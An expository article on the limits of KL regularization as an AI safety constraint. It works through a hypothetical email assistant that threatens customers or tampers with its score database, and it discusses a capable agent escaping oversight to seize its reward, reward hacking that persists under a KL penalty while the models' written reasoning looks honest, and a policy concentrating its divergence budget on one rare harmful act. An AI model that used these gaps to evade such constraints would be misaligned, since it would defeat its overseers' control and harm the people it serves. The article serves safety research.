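# Why a small KL divergence from a model of human behavior does not guarantee safe behavior

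## Why an optimized policy is tied to a model of human behavior

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. KL regularization discourages that system from straying far from a second system whose behavior the designers already find acceptable. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the idea comes from optimal control theory, and researchers first applied it to language models in 2019. Safety researchers have since hoped that if the second system is a model that predicts what humans would do, staying close to it might rule out things that no human would do.

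### The trouble with an imperfect reward

A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability, given everything that has happened so far. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its actions earn more reward. Designers either write the reward by hand or fit it to human ratings. In both cases it is a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true utility, which measures what the designers want. A policy can earn a high proxy reward while its true utility is low. For example, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites a racing game in which an agent earned a high score without completing the course.

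Losing a boat race does little harm, but in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a far more capable learner. It could recognize an incentive to escape human oversight and take over the process that sets its reward, if its actions could bring this about. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, they treat near-maximal reward as a warning sign. In many settings, a safety measure should at least keep the agent from getting near-maximal reward.

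An assistant that answers email for a small company might be rewarded with the score out of ten that each customer gives afterwards. Most ways to raise the score are things a good clerk would do anyway, such as answering the question, being polite and fixing the bill. But threatening to publish a customer's home address unless she gives full marks might also raise it. No clerk at the company would send that threat, but training on the score alone does nothing to discourage it.

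The proposal is to collect the emails that the clerks have written, train a model to predict them, and then train the assistant for high marks while holding it close to that model. Three policies are in play:

- The demonstrator, τ, is the trusted human policy, here the clerks.
- The imitator, β, is the learned model that predicts the demonstrator.
- The optimized policy, π, is the one trained for reward and tied to the imitator.

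Cohen and colleagues call these the trusted, base and proposed policies, and sum up the principle as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". The clerks may be slow or curt, and are trusted only to avoid the particular bad outcomes that worry the designers.

### What KL divergence measures

For a single choice among actions a, the divergence of the optimized policy from the imitator is

KL(π||β) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / β(a)]

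The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for an action to β's, averaged over the actions π takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Cohen and colleagues interpret the divergence as expected evidence. If π wrote the outgoing mail and an auditor is trying to tell whether π or β did, the divergence is how much evidence she should expect to find that it was π. Their definition counts only the assistant's own actions and takes the worst case over incoming messages, since nobody controls what customers write.

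Now sort all possible emails into ordinary replies and threats. Let the imitator give threats a probability of 0.001, and let the optimized policy raise that to 0.1. Then

KL(π||β) = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) ≈ 0.461 − 0.094 = 0.367 nats

Swapping the two policies gives a different answer:

KL(β||π) = 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.1) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9) ≈ −0.005 + 0.104 = 0.100 nats

In both calculations, threats are a hundred times more common under the optimized policy than under the imitator. KL(π||β) weights that change by how often the optimized policy sends threats, while KL(β||π) weights it by how often the imitator does, which is almost never. If the imitator gives threats zero probability, KL(π||β) is infinite and KL(β||π) is about 0.105. KL(π||β) is therefore the direction to use for safety. As *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) notes, KL(π||β) is finite only if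 the policy gives zero probability wherever the reference (here, the imitator) does.

A limit on KL divergence completely rules out an action only if the model of human behavior gives it zero probability, which language models seldom do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that they usually give every token (a word or piece of a word) some probability, although the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. Rare actions therefore usually carry a finite penalty, which grows only with the logarithm of their rarity.

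*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls KL(π||β) the "forward" divergence, while *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls it "reverse", so it is safer to write out the order of the two distributions than to use either name.

The order matters for a second reason. Training an imitator on human data reduces KL(τ||β), with the demonstrator first. This penalizes the imitator heavily for giving low probability to what the clerks do, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to what they never do. Suppose the clerks never send threats and the imitator gives threats a probability of 0.001. KL(τ||β) is then only 0.001 nats, and the optimized policy is 0.367 nats from the imitator. But KL(π||τ), the divergence of the optimized policy from the clerks themselves, is infinite, because the policy sometimes sends threats. This can happen because KL divergence is not a distance in the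 ordinary sense. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that KL(π||τ) can be infinite however small KL(τ||β) and KL(π||β) are.

### Totals and averages

An email is a long series of choices, one token after another. The chain rule connects the divergence of the whole to the divergences of the parts:

KL(whole episode) = E_π [ Σ_t KL(π(·|h_t) || β(·|h_t)) ]

where h_t is the history up to step t, and E_π is the average over the histories that π produces. The reason is simple enough. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over π gives the formula.

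*Potential emergence in LLM agents* uses a version of the same rule to split the divergence over full texts into the divergence over which kind of outcome the text leads to and the divergence within each kind. Neither part can be negative, so any policy that sends threats a tenth of the time must diverge from the imitator over full texts by at least the 0.367 nats computed for "threat or no threat".

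A small average KL divergence per token can add up to a large total. A mean of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a 1,000-token email, which corresponds to a probability ratio of e^10, or about 22,000. The average also doesn't show where the divergence occurs. The optimized policy might differ a little from the imitator at every word, or nearly all 10 nats might come from an opening sentence that commits the rest of the email to a threat, after which the imitator itself would predict threatening words. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence, which they bound over an agent's lifetime. Kwa and colleagues instead define the divergence as an expectation over the states that the policy reaches, so comparing figures from the two settings means little until the average is multiplied by the length.

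### A budget or a penalty

Designers can hold π close in two ways. With a KL budget, they set a hard limit on the total divergence, and the policy may collect whatever reward it can within it. With a KL penalty, they subtract a cost from the reward and let the policy decide how much divergence is worth buying:

maximize E[reward] − λ KL(π||β)

Most papers write β for the coefficient λ, which is unfortunate when β is also the imitator.

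For a fixed task, a KL penalty and a KL budget are nearly equivalent, since each penalty coefficient λ leads to some total divergence that the designers could have imposed directly. They differ when the policy finds an action with unusually high reward. The best policy under a penalty shifts the imitator's probabilities toward high-reward actions. In the two-action case, the odds of a threat are the imitator's odds multiplied by e^(Δ/λ), where Δ is the extra reward that a threat brings. Suppose λ is one mark per nat. If a threat earns five marks more than an ordinary reply, the optimized policy sends threats 13% of the time. If it earns eight marks more, the policy sends them 75% of the time. A budget of 0.367 nats would hold threats to 10% in both cases.

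Cohen and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a language model. Once the agent had found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, a fixed penalty per token no longer had much effect, and when they raised the penalty far enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They eventually built a policy that takes the budget as an input and cannot exceed it. Kwa and colleagues describe a compromise that keeps the penalty but adjusts its coefficient during training so that the divergence stays near a target.

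### The safety argument

The case for relying on all this comes down to four premises.

1. Dangerous acts are ones that the demonstrator would almost never do.
2. The imitator gives such acts correspondingly little probability.
3. A small KL divergence from the imitator keeps their probability small under the optimized policy.
4. The small probability that remains cannot do much harm or dominate what the policy optimizes.

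If all four premises are true, the company gets an assistant that scores higher than its clerks and sends almost no threats. But the premises are quite different kinds of claims, and support for one does little to support the others.

Keeping a policy close to a human demonstrator's behavior as a safety measure assumes that the demonstrator would be unlikely to act dangerously, which is an empirical claim. Even where this is true, the constraint can also discourage helpful actions that the demonstrator would be unlikely to take. Cohen and colleagues concede that any regularization strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

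The claim about the imitator concerns learning, and a good training score does not establish it, as the infinite KL(π||τ) above shows. It is also the premise that Cohen and colleagues challenge most directly, with a theorem that a policy can get near-optimal reward while diverging little from an ideal Bayesian imitator.

Premise 3 is mathematically true, so the argument depends on how small the KL divergence is. In the email example, a limit of about a third of a nat still allowed threats to become a hundred times more frequent.

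Premise 4 depends on the reward. Kwa and colleagues say the penalty is mainly meant to keep the policy where the reward's errors are small enough to do little damage. If the reward could mistakenly give a rare email an enormous score, even a small probability of sending that email might account for most of the policy's gain in expected reward.

### Where developers use KL terms today

The technique is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to human judgments and then train a language model to score well on it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a KL penalty as typical at this stage, and the reference is often a model fine-tuned on example responses. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists stable results and fluent text as motives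 for the penalty, along with less reward hacking, which is the exploitation of flaws in the reward. It also notes that if the reference sometimes produces bad outputs, the penalty discourages removing them, because that too is a departure from the reference.

Not all cutting-edge language models in 2026 are agents regularized in this way to a purely predictive base policy. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all of them were, and Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) repeated the sentence in the conference version, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Much of today's reinforcement learning trains models to reason at length about problems whose answers a program can check, and many developers have dropped the KL term from this training. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, omits it on the ground that a reasoning model will move far from its starting point anyway. *Olmo 3* (2025),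 the report on an open language model, calls the omission "a common practice" and reports no over-optimization as a result. The default coefficient in *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) is zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the term because a second model would not fit in the memory of the two processors available. Several of these recipes still clip each update, which limits how far the policy moves from its own recent version, but many small updates can take it far from its starting point.

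Other developers have kept the KL penalty. *APO* (2025) reports that dropping it speeds up learning on reasoning tasks but reduces general ability. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for research on catalysts, keeps it to prevent degraded language and "exploitative outputs". *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) includes it in its objective but reports that for mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can work better.

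Even when training includes a KL term, that term may not tie the policy to a model of human behavior. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy being trained. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the final model learns by minimizing its divergence from more than ten teacher models, each of which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. For such systems premise 2 has no obvious support, since the reference is no longer a prediction of what people do. All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their training methods, and others may train differently.

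A KL penalty also does not guarantee that a policy will leave flaws in its reward unexploited. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, trained models in settings that allowed reward hacking. They reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that models with a KL penalty still learned to hack, while the models' written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Because the experiment used a penalty and not a strict budget, it is stronger evidence against assuming that adding a KL term is enough than against the four premises.

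## What a KL bound does and does not limit

Premise 3 of the safety argument is that a policy with a small KL divergence from the imitator will rarely do what the imitator rarely does. The size of the divergence and the imitator's probability of taking an action together determine the exact limit on the policy's probability of taking it.

### The price of a rare act

Let q be the probability that the imitator sends a threat in some period, and p the probability that the optimized policy does. An auditor who learns only whether a threat went out has less to go on than one who reads all the mail, so she should expect no more evidence about which policy wrote it. This is the data-processing inequality. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, use it to reduce a divergence between complicated distributions to a divergence between two biased coins. If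 the total divergence is at most B nats, then

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ B

The left side of this formula gives the 0.367 nats needed to raise from 0.001 to 0.1 the probability that the company's assistant makes a threat.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues then simplify the limit. The terms p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) never add up to less than −ln 2, their value when p is one half, and the term −(1 − p) ln(1 − q) is never negative. That leaves p ln(1/q) − ln 2 ≤ B, or

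p ≤ (B + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

The rarity of the act enters only through its logarithm. Making a threat a thousand times rarer under the imitator therefore buys much less protection than one might expect. These are the highest probabilities that each budget allows the optimized policy:

| Total KL budget | Act has probability one in a million under the imitator | Act has probability one in a billion under the imitator |
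|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% |
| 13.8 nats | 100% | 70% |
| 20.7 nats | 100% | 100% |

The figures come from solving the exact inequality. The simpler formula is much looser for small budgets (5.7% instead of 1.2% in the top row) and nearly right for large ones. A policy can reach the exact limits by multiplying the probability of every threat by p/q and scaling everything else down by a common factor, so the rest of its mail looks just like the imitator's.

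In their introduction, Cohen and colleagues write that KL regularization ensures that bad outcomes unlikely under the base policy "remain very unlikely". This holds only for very small KL bounds. Under a bound of 0.1 nats, a policy can make a one-in-a-million act about 12,000 times more likely. Keeping that act's probability below one in a thousand requires a bound of less than 0.006 nats, and keeping it below one in a hundred thousand requires about 0.000014 nats.

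Best-of-n sampling gives a sense of how small that is. The system draws n responses from the imitator and keeps the one with the highest reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves under fairly general conditions that the result diverges from the imitator by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. Keeping the better of two responses, about the mildest optimization there is, can already produce a divergence of 0.19 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went up to the best of 60,000, for which this formula gives about 10 nats.

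Gao and colleagues describe KL divergence as a resource to be spent, and different methods can produce very different behavior with the same amount. Suppose a threat is the highest-scoring email and the imitator writes one in every million emails. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses uses about 10 nats but produces a threat only about 6% of the time, because most sets of 60,000 contain no threats. According to the table, a 10-nat bound allows threats 76% of the time. Best-of-n sampling never raises any response's probability more than n-fold, and a KL bound doesn't impose that limit.

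Here q is the total probability of all the texts that would carry out an act. Any particular 300-word email is extremely improbable, so a policy that could earn its reward only by producing that exact text would need a large KL divergence to do so. Doing an act a small fraction α of the time requires a KL divergence of roughly α ln(α/q). Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly, and the best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama 2 chat model. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Limiting KL divergence is therefore a good defense against gibberish. It is less effective against a threat in fluent English, because there are countless ways to word one and q is the sum of all their probabilities.

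The designers also need to know q. If they draw three million emails from the imitator and find no threats, they can be 95% confident that q is below one in a million. This assumes that they would recognize any threat and that the assistant will later receive the same kind of mail.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the inequality also holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, with the two policies' averages replacing p and q. If the damage from the imitator's mail averages a millionth of the worst possible damage, then under a budget of 1 nat the optimized policy's average can be as high as 9.5% of the worst possible. This guarantee applies only if the possible damage has an upper limit.

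If the imitator gives an act zero probability (q = 0), any finite KL budget forces the policy to give it zero probability too (p = 0). This is why Cohen and colleagues prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, which adds up absolute differences in probability and so lets a policy move a little probability onto an act that the imitator never performs. Language models seldom assign zero probability, so developers would have to create the zeros, for instance by discarding the least probable tokens at each step, as many text generators already do. But this may not rule out a threat, because a threat consists of ordinary words, each of which may be probable enough to keep.

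### What a KL penalty allows

With a penalty, there is no B to put into the table. The policy maximizes its expected reward minus λ KL(π||β), and the best policy is

π*(a) = β(a) e^(r(a)/λ) / Z

where r(a) is the reward for action a, and Z is the sum of β(a) e^(r(a)/λ) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this without calculus, from the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = λ ln[π*(a)/β(a)] + λ ln Z. Put this in place of the reward, and for any policy π the objective becomes

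E_π[r] − λ KL(π||β) = λ ln Z − λ KL(π||π*)

Since Z does not depend on π, the best choice is π = π*, which makes KL(π||π*) zero. Control theorists published versions of this result in the mid-2000s, and according to Dymetman, language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Mroueh notes that a hard budget leads to a policy of the same form, with λ set so that the divergence equals the budget.

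*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with β as the prior and e^(r/λ) as the evidence. On this reading, the model of human behavior is a starting point that a large enough reward can override.

Suppose an act has probability one in a million under the imitator and earns 1 more unit of reward than ordinary behavior. Under the optimal policy, the act becomes more likely than ordinary behavior when e^(1/λ) exceeds a million, which means λ is below 1/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.072. The act's probability rises abruptly as λ falls, from 0.015% at λ = 0.2 to 2.2% at λ = 0.1 and 99.8% at λ = 0.05. For this act, the budgets of 0.1, 1 and 10 nats in the table correspond to coefficients of 0.106, 0.086 and 0.067, so designers who find λ by trial and error have little margin. The threshold is also proportional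 to the extra reward, so it doubles to 0.145 if the act earns 2 units more. Designers therefore cannot tell which λ is safe without knowing the most that a dangerous act could earn.

Published coefficients are often below 0.072. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 when training language models on school mathematics problems with rewards for exact answers, and 0.04 in a baseline for its other experiments. With a coefficient of 0.001, a reward advantage of 1 would make π* favor any behavior to which the model of human behavior gives a probability above e^(−1000), so the penalty would offer no practical protection. This comparison is loose, because the training rescales rewards and the 0.04 penalty ties the policy to a recent copy of itself. Training also may not reach π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the standard algorithms optimize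 only approximations of the KL-regularized objective, whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program that checks the answers.

Training with a KL penalty changes the imitator's odds between two actions only when their rewards differ. If a threat and an honest reply earn the same reward, the ratio between them stays the same as in the imitator for any λ. That helps if the imitator's mix was good, but *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which it was not good enough. Some hacks earned reward along with correct answers, and ordinary training was already reducing the hacks' share. Raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 restored the base model's mix, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

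*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also argues that a KL penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The paper tests stronger penalties on a small language model against its own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable. That method reached higher quality at a moderate divergence. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that a KL penalty did not improve the quality of responses at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early. They measured quality with a second, larger reward model instead of human judgments, and warned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings.

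### Spending a budget at one moment

A KL budget for an episode or a lifetime limits a sum over time, and a policy adds nothing to that sum while it copies the imitator exactly. It can therefore reach any later moment with its whole budget unused. Suppose the company allows its assistant 13.8 nats over 10,000 emails, an average of 0.0014 nats each. The assistant can write 9,999 emails exactly as the imitator would, and in the remaining one send, with certainty, a threat to which the imitator gave a probability of one in a million.

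Per-token averages are misleading for the same reason. In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave a language model a KL budget of 10 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens, or 0.04 nats per token. Spread evenly, that is enough to shift every fifty-fifty choice between two words to about 64:36, which a reader might not notice. But if the model uses the whole budget on a single choice, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million option to 76%. The trained agents used a large share of the budget in their first few replies.

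There is evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning also concentrates its changes in a small fraction of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a language model's predictions before and after training on problems with checkable answers, using text written by the trained model. More than 83% of token positions showed almost no divergence after training with *DAPO*, which has no KL term, and over 98% after training with a more conservative method. The team then had one model write while inserting a few tokens chosen by the other. A small fraction of tokens from the trained model was enough to raise the original model's accuracy to the trained model's level, and a similarly small number of tokens from the original lowered the trained model's accuracy again.

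The team used a symmetric relative of KL divergence that cannot exceed ln 2 at any position, so the figures don't convert into nats of KL. They also don't measure how often training leads to harm, because the tasks were mathematics problems and the changes were improvements. But they do show that two policies can agree at nearly every step and still differ greatly in what they achieve, because a few choices determine the rest. Gao and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2022 that very small but well-targeted changes could alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

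The penalized optimum favors such choices. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, over many steps, it multiplies the imitator's probability for each action by e^(Q/λ), where Q is all the reward that follows from the action minus the penalty for any later divergence. In language-model training, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reward usually comes at the end of the response, while the penalty applies to each token. If an opening sentence commits an email to a high-scoring threat, its Q therefore includes the entire reward, and the sentences after it add little to the penalty.

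The KL divergence can be even smaller if the assistant makes threats only in a rare situation. The averaged definition that Kwa and colleagues use weights each situation by how often it arises. If the assistant threatens every customer who mentions a lawyer, and 1% of customers do, the divergence is 0.01 × 13.8 = 0.138 nats per email. Under Cohen and colleagues' worst-case definition, it is the full 13.8 nats, however rarely customers mention lawyers.

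### Which policy the bound concerns

All these limits compare the optimized policy with the imitator, but it is the clerks that the company trusts. Unlike distance on a map, KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The optimized policy can therefore be far from the clerks even when it is close to the imitator and the imitator is close to the clerks.

Cohen and colleagues prove this with a single example. For any ε between 0 and 1, however small, suppose the demonstrator τ never sends threats, while the imitator β and the optimized policy π both send them with probability ε/2. Then KL(π||β) is zero because π and β are identical, and KL(τ||β) is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But KL(π||τ) is infinite because it contains the term (ε/2) ln[(ε/2)/0].

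The optimizer has changed nothing in this example, so the infinite divergence comes entirely from the imitator. An infinite divergence also does not mean that the policy is dangerous, since a misspelling that no clerk would ever make is enough to produce one.

To see what else determines the divergence from the clerks, write ln(π/τ) as ln(π/β) + ln(β/τ) and average over what the optimized policy does:

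KL(π||τ) = KL(π||β) + E_π[ln(β/τ)]

Dymetman's proof uses the same step. The designers control KL(π||β). The other term, E_π[ln(β/τ)], is the imitator's error averaged over what the optimized policy does. It is large when the optimized policy often takes actions that are much more probable under the imitator than among the clerks.

Suppose the clerks send a threat once in a billion emails, the imitator gives threats a probability of 0.001, and the optimized policy sends them in a tenth of its emails. KL(π||β) is 0.367 nats, as before. The imitation error adds 0.1 × ln(0.001/0.000000001), or about 1.38 nats, so the policy's total divergence from the clerks is 1.75 nats. The policy sends threats a hundred times as often as the imitator and a hundred million times as often as the clerks.

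KL(τ||β) is still only 0.001 nats because it averages over what the clerks do, and they almost never send threats. Once the optimized policy sends threats a tenth of the time, an average over its actions gives the same error a hundred million times more weight.

A known limit on β/τ would repair this. If the imitator never gives any course of action more than C times the probability that the clerks give it, the error term is at most ln C, and

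KL(π||τ) ≤ KL(π||β) + ln C

whatever the optimizer does. The limit has to hold for whole sequences, which is demanding. If the imitator can exceed the clerks' probability by 1% at every token, the excess can compound to a factor of about 21,000 over a 1,000-token email, or 10 nats. Ideally C would be 1, so that the imitator never overestimates any action. Cohen and colleagues show that a budget measured from such an imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator. But two sets of probabilities that each add up to one can meet this condition only if they are identical, so their imitator leaves some of its probability unassigned and asks a human for help with the remainder.

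Training on human data does not supply such a limit. If the clerks never send threats, however, the data-processing inequality gives −ln(1 − q) ≤ KL(τ||β), so q, the imitator's probability of sending a threat, is at most roughly KL(τ||β). To bound q at one in a million this way, the designers would need KL(τ||β), summed over the whole period that q covers, to be about a millionth of a nat. They could not confirm this from the training loss, because the loss on average equals KL(τ||β) plus the entropy of the clerks' behavior, and the designers observe only the sum.

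Even a tiny KL(τ||β) measures how well the imitator matches the clerks only in situations in which they wrote. If a software fault gave the assistant access to the database of customer scores, and no clerk had ever had such access, the imitator could give tampering a probability of one half without affecting KL(τ||β). The optimized policy could then tamper with certainty while diverging from the imitator by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the policy's own actions could cause the fault, training for reward would tend to lead it to cause it. The ratio β/τ can be very large for acts without precedent, because nothing in the data rules them out.

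## Why a Bayesian imitator gives weight to actions no human has taken

Premise 2 of the safety argument is that the imitator gives little probability to acts that the demonstrator would almost never do. But the imitator learns from a record of what people did, which can show that no clerk has threatened a customer or altered the scores, but not that no clerk would. Some acts are missing because the clerks would refuse to do them, others because the occasion never arose, and a few because a clerk will do them but hasn't yet. The record alone doesn't distinguish these cases. According to Cohen and colleagues, this is why a Bayesian imitator in a new situation must give meaningful credence to many actions that the demonstrator would never take.

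### A million emails without a threat

Suppose that each email has the same unknown chance θ of containing a threat, and that the imitator starts out considering every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. For a given θ, the probability of n clean emails in a row is (1 − θ)^n. Averaging over all values of θ gives

P(n clean emails) = ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)^n dθ = 1/(n + 1)

By the same formula, the probability of n + 1 clean emails is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the probability that the next email is clean after n clean ones. What remains is the probability of a threat:

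P(threat in the next email) = 1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) recounts its best-known use. Laplace believed that the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days since creation, so he put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

If the imitator gives an act probability q, a policy that performs the act with certainty has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) nats from the imitator. After a million emails without a threat, the imitator gives a threat in the next one a probability of about one in a million, so a policy that is certain to make the threat has a divergence of 13.8 nats. After a trillion such emails, the divergence is 27.6 nats, so a million times as much data only doubles it.

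Laplace's rule may seem to learn too little from evidence, because its uniform prior gives zero probability to any exact value of θ, including zero. The hypothesis that clerks never send threats therefore starts with probability zero, and no record can raise it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates this with ravens. After we observe a million ravens, all black, the rule still implies certainty that not all ravens are black.

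Hutter repairs this by giving half the prior probability to the universal hypothesis, here "never", and spreading the other half evenly. After n clean emails, "never" has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). The remaining 1/(n + 2) stays with the evenly spread half, which still predicts a threat with probability 1/(n + 2). The overall prediction is the product:

P(threat in the next email) = 1/(n + 2)²

Squaring the probability doubles the KL divergence that a threat adds, to 27.6 nats after a million emails and 55.3 after a trillion. A stronger prior raises it further, by another 13.8 nats if "never" gets all but a millionth of the prior. But if the million emails include a single threat, "never" is false, and the predicted probability returns to what the uniform prior would give, 2/(n + 2), which corresponds to 13.1 nats.

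These KL divergences are for a threat in one particular email. A policy that needs to make only one threat, in any email, can do so with a smaller divergence. After a record of n emails with no threats, an imitator with a uniform prior assigns a probability of about one half to at least one threat in the next n emails.

| Clean emails on record | Threat in the next email, uniform prior | Threat in the next email, half the prior on "never" | At least one threat in as many emails again, uniform prior | At least one threat in as many emails again, half the prior on "never" |
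|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 13.8 nats | 27.6 nats | 0.69 nats | 14.5 nats |
| One billion | 20.7 nats | 41.4 nats | 0.69 nats | 21.4 nats |
| One trillion | 27.6 nats | 55.3 nats | 0.69 nats | 28.3 nats |

Suppose the imitator has a uniform prior over how often humans make threats, and its record of human behavior contains none. A policy that is certain to make at least one threat over a further period as long as the record then needs a KL divergence of only about 0.69 nats from the imitator, however long the record is. Putting half the prior on "never" roughly doubles the divergence needed to make a threat at the next step, but the divergence needed falls by almost half if the policy can make the threat at any time over a long period.

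### Why the imitator leaves room for the unseen

Designers could make the KL penalty infinite by giving every hypothesis except "never" a prior probability of zero. This would violate Cromwell's rule, which says that only logical truths and falsehoods should get a probability of 1 or 0. Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that reflects the evidence, so a prior of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. An imitator that began certain of "never" would therefore remain certain even after reading a threat.

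With Haldane's prior, which puts nearly all its weight on values of θ close to 0 or 1, the imitator gives zero probability to a threat in the next email after seeing even one clean email. Hutter calls such predictions "unacceptably overconfident". The company might want zero probability for threats, but the same prior would also give zero probability to everything else the clerks have not done yet, such as answering a question about a product recall. The first time a clerk answered one, the imitator's log loss would be infinite.

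The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 building on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates how often clerks will do something new. If the company sorts 10,000 emails by what the clerk does in them, and 30 kinds of act appear exactly once, then the probability that the next email contains a kind of act absent from the record is about 30/10,000, or 0.3%. This is because an email removed at random from the record has a 30 in 10,000 chance of containing a kind of act that appears in none of the other 9,999. Comparing the next email with all 10,000 is almost the same as comparing the removed email with the other 9,999, so the probability is about the same.

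An imitator that predicts the clerks well must therefore reserve about 0.3% of its probability for acts it has never observed. This estimate covers only the total, not the probability of any particular act. If threats get a thousandth of the total, their probability is three in a million, and making one adds 12.7 nats to the KL divergence. The increase could be far larger if the imitator can infer that a threat is not the sort of new thing these clerks do.

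Laplace's rule doesn't determine how to divide the reserve, because the result depends on how someone sorts the acts. Hutter shows this by recording ravens as black, white or colored, instead of black or not black. With a uniform prior over the proportions of the three colors, the probability that the next raven is not black roughly doubles, although the birds are the same. An imitator therefore needs a way to measure which new acts resemble old ones, and this has to come from its models of the clerks.

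### Averaging over models

A Bayes mixture, ξ, starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model ν gives a probability for every possible next action, given the history so far, and has a prior weight w(ν). After a history h, its weight becomes

w(ν|h) ∝ w(ν) ν(h)

where ν(h) is the probability that the model gave to the actions in h. The mixture then predicts the next action a with the weighted average

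ξ(a|h) = Σ_ν w(ν|h) ν(a|h)

Laplace's rule is a special case in which each model is one value of θ and an integral replaces the sum.

The mixture comes with a strong guarantee, provided that the true demonstrator τ is on the list. Since τ contributes its own term to the average, ξ gives every history at least w(τ) times the probability that τ gives it. The logarithm of τ's probability divided by ξ's therefore never exceeds ln[1/w(τ)]. The chain rule splits this total into steps, which gives the bound that Hutter (2006) states in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*:

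Σ_t E_τ[KL(τ(·|h_t) || ξ(·|h_t))] ≤ ln[1/w(τ)]

If the correct model of the clerks had a prior weight of one in a million, the imitator's divergences over an unlimited number of emails would add up to at most 13.8 nats, so on average no more than 138 of those emails could have a divergence above 0.1 nats.

The proviso is restrictive. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, make the same assumption about their own imitator and concede that it is infeasible in many contexts, since a computational model will always differ somewhat from a real demonstrator. Even when the assumption holds, the bound, like any limit on KL(τ||β), covers only histories that the demonstrator generates. It also doesn't limit when errors occur, so an imitator can be nearly perfect for years and still make a large error later.

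One model in the mixture, the honest model, predicts that clerks will never alter their customer scores. Another, the tampering model, makes the same predictions until a clerk first gains access to the score database, and then predicts that she will give herself full marks. No clerk has had access yet, so both models have assigned the same probability to every email on record, and Bayes' rule has multiplied their weights by the same factors. If the prior favored the honest model by 1,000 to 1, the posterior still does, however many emails are on record.

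Suppose that these are the only two models left and that a software fault now opens the database. The imitator gives tampering a probability of 1/1,001, for a price of 6.9 nats. Under Laplace's rule, more data at least raised the price slowly, but here more data of the same kind doesn't raise it at all. (An imitator that used the lowest probability given by any plausible model, instead of the average, would give tampering zero.)

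This is compatible with the convergence guarantee. If a clerk gained access and behaved honestly, the imitator would have given her conduct a probability of 1,000/1,001, and its loss would be 0.001 nats. A bound of 13.8 nats allows thousands of such errors, and any one of them might let an optimizer tamper with a KL divergence from the imitator of only 6.9 nats.

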